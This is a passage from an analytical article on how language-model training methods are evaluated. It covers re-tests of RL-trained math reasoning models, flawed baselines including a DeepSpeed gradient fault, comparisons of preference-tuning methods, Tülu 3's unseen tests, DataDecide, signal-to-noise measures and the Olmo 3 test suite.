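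Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They also recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p for each model and keeping those values for every benchmark. Two models in the same comparison may therefore use different values, though the procedure for choosing them is the same.

### Nine models re-tested against one baseline

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published models on six mathematics benchmarks, using LightEval and one type of rented machine. They ran AIME and AMC ten times and the other benchmarks three times.

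The largest group of models starts from R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on solutions written by its much larger model R1. Other teams then trained it further with RL. The table shows the averages and, for AIME, the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 71.5 | 84.9 | 30.5 | 52.4 |
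| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 75.0 | 85.1 | 30.4 | 53.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 73.0 | 84.1 | 29.2 | 53.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 69.2 | 84.2 | 28.6 | 51.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 72.5 | 86.6 | 30.0 | 53.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 31.7 | 54.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 78.8 | 87.9 | 30.8 | 56.5 |
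| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 31.0 | 55.5 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. Under the shared setup, the three models scored between 28.9 and 31.3 on AIME'24, against 28.7 for the model they started from. Two L1 models, trained to give shorter answers, did not improve either. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both AIME tests and about 3 on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust, significant gains across benchmarks.

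The ± figures describe how much single runs vary, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise (√10 ≈ 3.2). On AIME'24, run-to-run noise therefore gives R1-Distill's average a standard error of 1.5 points and DeepScaleR's 2.1. The 8.3-point gap between them is more than three times its own standard error of 2.6, so this noise is unlikely to explain it.

One of the paper's figures obscures this by comparing the trained models' averages with the full range of R1-Distill's single runs. The caption suggests that none of the methods significantly beats the starting model. A fair comparison would use R1-Distill's average too.

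The ± figures omit a larger error, which comes from the small number of problems. By Miller's formula, R1-Distill's score has a standard error of roughly 6.7 points from the choice of these 30 problems rather than 30 others that are equally hard. Much of this error should cancel when two models answer the same problems, but the published averages do not show how much. DeepScaleR's gain is convincing mainly because it was nearly the same size on a second set of 30 problems.

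By the same reasoning, FastCuRL deserves more credit than Hochlehnert and colleagues give it. It gained 4.7 points on AIME'25, more than twice the run-to-run standard error of the difference, although they write that its gains did not carry over significantly to that benchmark. It also beat DeepScaleR on AMC'23 and OlympiadBench. STILL-3, by contrast, gained 6.0 points on AIME'24 but only 1.7 on AIME'25.

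The paper also treats the lower AIME'25 scores of RL-trained models as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a method improved results on familiar tests without improving mathematical ability in general. But AIME'25 may be harder, since R1-Distill itself scored 6.4 points lower on it and DeepScaleR dropped by a similar 6.7. A method's gain on each test is better evidence than the drop in its score, and by that measure only some of the methods look overfitted.

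### Gains from base models and from reasoning traces

RL helped more when it started from a base model. The first three rows of the next table show RL on base models. The last three show instruction-tuned models that developers fine-tuned on reasoning traces, which are full solutions written by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Trained model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
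| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero (RL) | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 | 29.0 → 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR (RL) | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 | 64.3 → 76.5 | 29.0 → 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero (RL) | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 | 30.1 → 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | s1.1 (SFT) | 12.3 → 19.0 | 7.3 → 21.0 | 77.1 → 80.8 | 38.7 → 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker (SFT) | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 | 38.7 → 55.6 |
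| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker2 (SFT) | 12.3 → 53.0 | 7.3 → 41.0 | 77.1 → 81.6 | 38.7 → 46.9 |

The RL gains on MATH500 and OlympiadBench are far too large to be noise. Oat-Zero and LIMR gained 7 to 10 points on AIME'24 but nothing on AIME'25, which is the best evidence of overfitting in the study. Open Reasoner Zero improved on both. On Minerva it scored 31.6, below the 34.9 of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model, although Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it beat that model by large margins on every benchmark.

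Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces raised scores on nearly every benchmark, and these gains carried over to AIME'25. OpenThinker2 is a partial exception, scoring far above OpenThinker on AIME but below it on MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, which OpenThinker2's developers had not included in their announcement.

From these results, Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT is the more mature method and generalises better. The gains are real, but this comparison doesn't isolate the training method. OpenThinker learned from solutions by R1, a much stronger model, while an RL-trained model learns mostly from its own attempts. R1-Distill had also been through SFT on R1's solutions before anyone applied RL to it, so the easiest gains may already have been made. One of the models listed under SFT, Eurus2 Prime, comes from a paper on process reinforcement.

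The gains from SFT and RL also changed differently as k increased in pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On AIME'24, the RL model DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. The lead of the SFT model s1.1-7B grew from 5.7 to 10.9 and then 13.5. DeepScaleR apparently became more reliable on problems that R1-Distill could already solve occasionally, while s1.1 learned to solve new ones. On AIME'25, DeepScaleR kept about half of its lead with ten attempts. These leads are uncertain, as the paper gives DeepScaleR's single-attempt lead on AIME'25 as 4.4 points in the pass@k comparison and 8.0 in the main results.

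The base model and the trained model must get the same number of attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers give the trained model many attempts and the base model one or five. Part of the reported gain comes from the extra attempts.

### Baselines that researchers measured too low

A poor setup often lowers a model's score more before training than after, because training teaches the model to answer in the format the test expects. In a 2025 analysis of seven widely shared RL papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared each paper's score for the starting model with the score in Alibaba's official releases or in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was much too low. In several, even the trained model scored lower than other evaluators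 had found for the starting model.

Their first case is *Spurious Rewards*, which found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH500 even when its rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. The paper gave the starting model's score as about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. This table shows what the reported gains would be if the starting score were 64.3% and the trained models' scores stayed the same.

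| What earned the reward | Reported gain | Gain over a start of 64.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Correct answers, one training example | 24.4 | about 9 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 | about 6 |
| The right answer format | 16.4 | about 1 |

A reader objected that the analysis had not re-run the trained models, and that the original gains would stand if a better setup simply added 15 points to every model. The analysts agreed that re-testing everything in one setup would be best, but replied that, to their knowledge, the papers' trained models had not been released. They defended the higher starting score by citing scores of 63.6 and 64.8 from two other papers.

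The objection is right about what the analysis can establish. The gain from random rewards probably lies between 6 and 21 points, and nobody can narrow that range without the trained models or their saved answers. The original papers therefore give too little evidence for their claims, but this doesn't show that the claims are false. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish the models and the individual outputs.

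Later experiments suggest that some of these effects are real but depend on the starting model. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these claims on different models and tasks, including claims about training on a single example and training with inaccurate rewards. These techniques worked mainly where the model was already strong on the task, as measured by pass@k. Ordinary RL also worked on harder tasks, where the techniques did not. This fits the finding in *Spurious Rewards* that the same rewards often failed with Llama and OLMo models.

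### A baseline that researchers trained badly

Measuring a baseline accurately doesn't make the comparison fair if the baseline was trained incorrectly. Reasoning models are usually trained with SFT on reasoning traces, followed by RL. In 2025, several groups proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine the two in one stage, and reported that they outperformed this sequence. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this advantage to faults in the SFT baselines.

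The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, a program can split each batch of training examples into micro-batches, calculate the required changes to the model (the gradients) for each, and add them up before updating the model. From September 2024, DeepSpeed passed only the first micro-batch's gradients to the optimiser if it was keeping the optimiser's data in the computer's main memory. It gave no error message.

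The other fault was in the training toolkit OpenRLHF, which averaged the error within each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as a token in the second. The choice between micro and macro averages therefore arises in training too.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the two faults separately and together. On five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, the SFT baseline averaged 48.3 with both faults, 49.1 with only the averaging fixed, 53.4 with only the optimiser fixed and 54.0 with both fixed. Training the baseline in verl, a separate toolkit, gave 53.8. The mixed methods' code also ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser fault lowered only the baseline's score.

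The next table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, and the last column averages ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

| Method | Where the score comes from | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, repaired | Limozin and colleagues, three training runs | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL | Limozin and colleagues, three training runs | 57.0 | 59.9 |
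| SRFT | its own paper | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | its own paper | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | its own paper | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY | its own paper | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY | Limozin and colleagues, one training run | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT | Limozin and colleagues, one training run | 48.8 | 56.2 |

The repaired sequence beats SRFT, the best mixed method, by 3.8 points on mathematics, but this compares a new measurement with SRFT's published score, not two results from a shared harness. LUFFY scored 3.8 points lower when Limozin and colleagues trained and tested it themselves, so retraining and retesting a method can change its score by as much as this lead. If SRFT's score also fell, a common test would widen the lead, but nobody has run one. SRFT is still 2.6 points ahead in the other subjects.

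SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times lower than the other groups used. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, it scored 48.3 on the benchmarks used for the repairs. With the usual settings, it scored 53.8. SRFT scored 55.9 on the same benchmarks, so its advantage over plain SFT shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the sequence averaged 43.7 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with a reported 21.5 for the best mixed method, HPT. The earlier papers used a simpler prompt for Llama because it could not follow the full one in their experiments, though it could after proper SFT. This difference in prompts makes the exact 22.2-point gap doubtful, but SFT alone reached 33.9, and the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues re-ran scored only 14.4 and 15.6.

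RL also looks more effective in these results than in the 2025 re-test. RL after sound SFT added 4.8 points on mathematics with Qwen and 9.8 with Llama, and the averages varied by only a few tenths of a point between complete training runs. As in the earlier study, the gain was larger on AIME'24 (6.8 points) than on AIME'25 (1.6). Most of the benefit came early. A version with 50 RL steps instead of 500 scored 55.6 and used less computation than LUFFY or ReLIFT.

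No evaluation harness could have revealed the DeepSpeed fault, because the faulty baseline really was a worse model and its low score was correct. Limozin and colleagues recommend training the baseline in a second, independently written toolkit, which can expose such a fault. They acknowledge that mixed training might still help if it started from a properly fine-tuned model, which none of the papers had tried.

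### Preference-tuning methods compared

The most common method of preference tuning is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023. For each answer a, it measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

g(a) = ln P(a | q) − ln P₀(a | q)

Here q is the prompt, P is the model in training and P₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Training then reduces

loss = ln(1 + e^(−β × (g(preferred) − g(rejected))))

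The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and β controls how strongly. Researchers have since published dozens of variants. SimPO, for example, drops the frozen copy, averages each answer's log-probability over its length and sets a minimum margin between the two answers.

Comparisons under one setup have not produced a consistent winner. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested DPO variants on the Open LLM Leaderboard's benchmarks, starting from base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. ORPO had the highest average when training started from the base models, but different variants led on different benchmarks when it started from the instruction-tuned ones. ORPO includes ordinary SFT on the preferred answers, and the base models had not yet had any SFT, so this result may be weak evidence about its preference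 tuning.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 methods, including DPO, running each method five times. The training data came from GSM8K, and the LM Evaluation Harness scored every model on that benchmark. DPO averaged 49.8%, while ORPO scored highest at 53.9% and SimPO lowest at 38.2%. After a correction for 19 comparisons, no other method was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

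Li concludes that the choice among such loss functions changes scores by about 1 point, but the experiment is too small to support that. Scores typically varied by about 2 points between runs, so five runs per method would usually miss a true gain of 5 points at the corrected threshold. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points could therefore be real. The training program also did not pass the seed to the part that orders the data, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical training losses in all five runs, so it is unclear what the reported variation in their scores measures.

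Li's other main result concerns model size. The table gives GSM8K accuracy under a strict extraction rule that requires the expected answer format.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO, a DPO variant | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

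SimPO goes from last place to first at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the reversal to scale and notes that format contributes, but format may account for most of it. With a more flexible extraction rule, the 7B SimPO model scores 4.9 points lower and the SFT model 3.9 points higher, so SimPO's lead falls from 9.4 points to 0.6. If each model's higher score is used, the lead is 5.5 points. The 3B scores also mostly reflect format, since the untrained 3B model scores 62.9 under the flexible rule.

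The differences between methods nearly disappeared on tests that the training did not target. Li compared SFT, SimPO, KTO, DPO and an online RL method at 1.5 billion parameters. The best and worst methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.5 points apart on MATH, which is less than the standard error of a single MATH score. Their averages on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande were also within 0.5 points of each other, and none differed noticeably from that of the model without this training.

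A method's settings can matter more than the choice of method. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, compared preference-tuning methods while developing Ai2's post-training recipe. Every method started from the same fine-tuned model, which had an average score of 55.7, and used the same preference data.

| Method | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
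| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO, an RL method with a learned reward | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO was both the best and the worst method, depending on its settings. It was tried with six settings and plain DPO with only one, so the table cannot show that the length-normalised version is better. Settings may also explain SimPO's poor results in Li's small models. Li set SimPO's β to 0.1, while Lambert and colleagues followed earlier work and used 2 and 10.

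### Development tests and unseen tests in Tülu 3

Developers who choose data and settings by benchmark scores gradually fit the model to those benchmarks, even if no test question enters the training data. To measure this, Lambert and colleagues divided their benchmarks into a development set, which guided their decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at until the models were finished. Both sets cover the same skills, except that the unseen set has no safety test.

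Many development tasks use solved examples laid out as a conversation. For the unseen tasks, Ai2 wrote prompts closer to ordinary use, with clear instructions and no solved examples. A gain that carries over to the unseen tasks therefore holds up when both the questions and the setup change.

The recipe starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applies SFT, then length-normalised DPO, then RL with rewards from programs that check the answers. This table gives the change in score from the end of SFT to the finished model.

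| Skill | Development → unseen benchmark | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU → GPQA | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard → AGIEval | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | MATH → DeepMind Mathematics | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Coding | HumanEval → BigCodeBench | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Following instructions | IFEval → IFEval-OOD | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
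| Average | | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the gains carried over to the unseen tests. Most came from DPO, which added 2.0 points for the 8B model and 3.4 for the 70B model. RL added 0.5 points for the 8B model and nothing for the 70B model. The coding changes are hard to interpret because the unseen coding benchmark has only 148 tasks, so a 4-point change is a difference of about six tasks.

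The gains in mathematics clearly failed to carry over. DPO raised the 8B model's score by 10.5 points on MATH but only 0.7 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues blame the answer format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and their models kept using it on DeepMind Mathematics, where it was not called for. This interfered with the reasoning and also made the extraction rule miss answers. Some of the missing gain may therefore be due to faulty scoring.

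When the mathematics data was left out of SFT, the 8B model scored 8.0 points lower on MATH and 9.0 lower on DeepMind Mathematics, so that data helped on both. Without the synthetic "persona" data, which includes examples of following precise instructions, the model scored 19.2 points lower on IFEval but 0.4 higher on IFEval-OOD. IFEval checks 25 kinds of constraint, such as a required length, and IFEval-OOD checks 52 different ones. The model had apparently learned from the persona data to meet IFEval's 25 constraints, but not to follow precise instructions in general.

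The split also changes how Tülu 3 compares with Meta's instruction-tuned models. On the development set, Tülu 3 leads Llama 3.1 Instruct by about 2 points at both sizes, and most of that lead remains without the safety tests. On the unseen set, Tülu 3 trails by 2.2 points at 8B and 4.1 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues call the results comparable and warn that Meta may have used some of these benchmarks in development. That cannot explain Llama's lead on IFEval-OOD, because Ai2 had only just written that test. Llama also leads on HREF, Ai2's other new test, but a Llama model judges most of the HREF answers and may favour its own family's style.

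### Coding gains and the scaffold

A coding agent's scaffold can matter more than its training. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used "harness" to mean an agent scaffold. They trained Qwen3-8B with RL on its own attempts in four scaffolds: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with the same hidden checks in every scaffold.

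The study compared two ways of grouping attempts for RL, which rewards each attempt relative to its group's average. If every attempt at a task succeeds in OpenHands and fails in Aider, grouping by scaffold gives the model nothing to learn from, because all the attempts in each group did equally well. Grouping across scaffolds favours the OpenHands attempts, which may teach the model to solve the problem or merely to use OpenHands.

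Compared with SFT alone, RL raised the average success rate by 0.48 percentage points when it used comparisons within scaffolds and by 0.77 when it used comparisons across them. The 99% interval for the larger gain, −0.21 to 1.75, includes zero. Success rates varied far more between scaffolds, from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands, averaged over all versions of the model. In a fifth, very simple scaffold not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither significant.

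These differences in points understate the possible benefit. The fine-tuned model initially solved only about 5.7% of the tasks, so a gain of 0.77 points would be a relative improvement of about one seventh. The low success rate also makes this a weak test of RL for coding, and a stronger model might learn more from the same attempts. Le and colleagues also trained mostly on a fixed collection of attempts, whereas RL usually collects new ones as the model improves. When they refreshed the collection once, halfway through training, the success rate in the unfamiliar scaffold rose by 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.85 to 1.10.

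## Comparing pretraining data and base models under one setup

Training the base model takes over 90% of the computation in Ai2's development process, according to *Olmo 3*, so Ai2's researchers cannot train a full-size model on every dataset they consider. They train small models on the candidate datasets, compare the scores, and assume that the best dataset for the small models would also be best at full size. The differences in score can be small. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* compares two tokenisers using models with a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The model with the new tokeniser scored 60.6 on OLMES, and the one with the old tokeniser scored 59.8.

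A different prompt template for one of the models could have reversed that result, so this work depends heavily on a fixed setup. Even with a shared setup, a 0.8-point difference isn't reliable, since two runs with the same tokeniser might differ by nearly as much. Ai2 also had outside research in favour of larger vocabularies.

Gu and colleagues note that teams often leave their evaluations during training underspecified. A fixed setup avoids that and lets one team build on another's results. *OPEN-1B* (2026) set out to compare its model with OLMo 2 1B, but Ai2 had not published that model's scores on five of the ten OLMES tasks. The OPEN-1B team therefore ran a fixed version of the OLMES harness on Ai2's public checkpoint, and their MMLU score of 26.9 matched the published one.

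### How often a small model picks the better corpus

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether small models are a reliable guide to choosing training data. They trained 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 corpora (bodies of training text), 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora include web collections such as C4, FineWeb and DCLM, mixtures of them, and versions with one source removed or a stricter quality filter. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter.

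The better of two corpora is the one whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average accuracy on the ten OLMES tasks. Magnusson and colleagues used the completion formulation (CF), since models this small can rarely use answer letters, and all the available questions instead of samples of 1,000. They then counted how often small models gave the same answer:

decision accuracy = pairs of corpora in the same order at both sizes / all pairs

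The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and guessing which corpus in each pair is better would be right half the time. Comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the right answer for about 80% of the pairs. Training one of these models takes about 2% of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter run, because the model and its training text are each about a seventh of the size.

No method could be expected to reach 100%, because the large models' scores are uncertain. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points on most tasks. The average of three such runs has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so chance determines which corpus scores higher in some close comparisons on a single task.

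The benchmarks differ greatly in how much training computation is needed before their scores predict the better corpus. ARC-Easy scores did so with a hundred-thousandth of the target computation, while HellaSwag scores needed far more. BoolQ scores predicted little better than chance until they came from partly trained models of the full billion-parameter size.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried to predict large models by extrapolating from several small sizes. Their standard method first fits a curve for the loss L, the model's prediction error, as a function of the training computation C, and then converts loss into accuracy:

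L = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The other letters are constants fitted to the small models. In principle, the fitted formula can predict that a corpus that is behind at small sizes will overtake another at larger ones, which a ranking at one size cannot. But none of the eight versions tested led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same amount of computation.

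Changing the scoring measure helped more, because accuracy misses much of a small model's early progress. Ranking small models by answer probabilities instead correctly predicted which of two corpora would give higher accuracy at the target size for more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks. This took 0.01% of the target computation, roughly enough to train a model with 10 million parameters. Accuracy became the better predictor once the small models were trained with about a tenth of the target computation, which is a reason to switch to accuracy as the small models grow.

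The main limit is that the "large" models have only a billion parameters. It is not known whether the same 80% would hold when choosing between corpora for a model 30 times larger. Success also depends on the candidates, since ranking a good corpus above a poor one is easier than choosing between two versions of the same quality filter.

### Signal and noise

Why do some benchmarks guide these choices better than others? Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain much of the difference with two quantities:

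signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over models trained with similar computation

noise = standard deviation / average score, over the last few checkpoints of one model

Suppose a group of models scores between 40 and 50 on a benchmark, with an average of 45. The signal is 10/45, or 0.22. If a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.9 points over its last checkpoints, the noise is 0.9/45, or 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 11. A test on which every model guesses can have low noise, but it also has almost no signal, which Madaan and colleagues' ratio could not show.

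Measuring noise between checkpoints avoids having to train a model several times. To check that it is a fair substitute, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also varied more between these runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). Anyone can make this measurement if the developer releases the checkpoints, as Ai2 did again in November 2026 for the five small models in *Introducing Olmicro*.

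The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy across the OLMES benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone was a good guide. This figure may be slightly inflated, because the researchers considered about 20 measures of spread and chose the one that gave the best correlation. The measure they chose also depends entirely on the two most extreme models, so one very poor corpus can produce a strong signal even if the test cannot separate the other 24.

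Heineman and colleagues tried three ways to improve the ratio. The first was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios gave a higher ratio than using all 57 and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, but the smaller test covers much less knowledge. The researchers suggest that a low ratio can also reveal faulty questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects known to contain many errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would put about 7 of them there.

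The second was to average each model's score over its last few checkpoints. Doing this for both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Decision accuracy on individual benchmarks usually changed by less than a point, and on a few it fell slightly.

The third change had the largest effect. It replaces the usual score with bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts the correct answer:

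bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / number of bytes in the answer

The table shows how well results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking of models with a billion. Lower values are better.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct decisions, usual score | Correct decisions, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
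| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |

The ratio is an imperfect guide even here. It doubled on PIQA, where decisions did not improve, and hardly changed on HellaSwag, where they improved by 21 points.

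The mathematics results need more caution. Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same measure at both sizes, so the last column shows how well bits per byte in a small model predicts bits per byte in a large one, but a developer usually wants to know which large model will solve more problems. When Magnusson and colleagues used answer probabilities in small models to predict accuracy in large ones, decision accuracy on the two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance. It passed 80% only when the large models were also ranked by probability. Billion-parameter models solve so few of these problems that ranking them by accuracy may not be meaningful.

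### The tests behind Olmo 3

Ai2 built the test suite for Olmo 3 on these findings. Its researchers grouped benchmarks that rank models alike and tested models across a ten-million-fold range of training computation to see where each benchmark becomes informative. They use the resulting Base Easy suite, which measures bits per byte, to guide experiments with models below about a billion parameters, and the Base Main suite, which uses ordinary scores, to guide decisions about the full-size model.

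They estimated noise from the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and signal from ten outside models trained with similar amounts of computation. CruxEval, which asks a model to predict a program's input or output, was too noisy for the coding average, so they kept it as a separate score. On other coding tasks, they reduced noise by giving the model more attempts at each problem. The full collection has 43 tasks, over four times as many as for OLMo 2.

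Ai2 then used Base Easy to help choose the pretraining data for Olmo 3. It trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources. For each task, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the proportions of the mixture, and they searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The final models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the larger is about a thousand times the size of the models used to choose its data. *DataDecide* supports predictions across a much smaller gap in model size.

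A single task can make even a carefully chosen suite misleading. On the nine tasks in Base Main's question-answering group, Olmo 3 32B averages 79.8 and Google's Gemma 3 27B averages 73.5 under the same setup. But that setup suits Gemma very badly on CoQA, where it scores only 12.4 when it writes its answers, compared with 95.8 on a multiple-choice version of the task. Without the written version of CoQA, Gemma would lead by 0.7 points instead of trailing by 6.3.

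Later projects have reused the suite. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares Olmo 3 7B with a model of the same size that mixes recurrent and attention layers, after both were trained on 6 trillion tokens. The mixed design scores higher in all five groups, by 0.4 to 3.8 points. *ArchSpace* (2026), a project for comparing model designs, uses Base Main without the coding tasks. During mid-training, a later stage that usually uses more specialised data, the average score rose from 26.2 to 40.5 for an Olmo 3 design and from 27.9 to 46.3 for a Qwen3.5 design. Some of the rise may come from a longer input limit in the second test. Because the two designs used different amounts of computation, *ArchSpace* focuses on how each design's score changed.

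A later training stage can therefore change scores far more than most differences between designs or corpora. Ai2 kept material that resembles test tasks, such as question-and-answer pairs, out of Olmo 3's main pretraining data because it has an outsized effect on test results and would have obscured the value of the other sources.

### Models that have practised the format

A shared format is unfair if some models have been trained on it and others haven't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. A developer can do it without using the test questions themselves, by adding exercises in the style of the test to the pretraining data or simply by choosing data for its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers regard both practices as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

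They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, with the LM Evaluation Harness and the same settings as the Open LLM Leaderboard. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the pretraining computation, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The main quantity, θ, is the newer models' average advantage for the same computation, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

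The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. On GSM8K the models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21. On MMLU the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16.

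A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave a copy of each older model some training on the task. The trained copies gained an advantage over the originals similar to that of the newer models, but it disappeared after both groups received further training.

The clearest evidence about format comes from ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, where newer models had no significant advantage in CF. A large advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions in the multiple-choice formulation (MCF), then disappeared after all the models had trained on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, switching from MCF to CF removed the advantage without any tuning. Practice at choosing a letter would produce this pattern, but memorising test questions would not.

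This matters for OLMES because it reports the score from whichever formulation a model does better on, which is usually MCF for a strong model. Two models with equal knowledge can get different scores if only one was trained on multiple-choice questions. *DataDecide* is less exposed because it uses CF throughout, but its choice of data is still a concern. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that some "high-quality" corpora may do well partly because they contain more text that resembles the tests. They point to DCLM-Baseline, one of the 25 corpora in *DataDecide*, whose creators filtered it using a popular post-training dataset as an example of good text.

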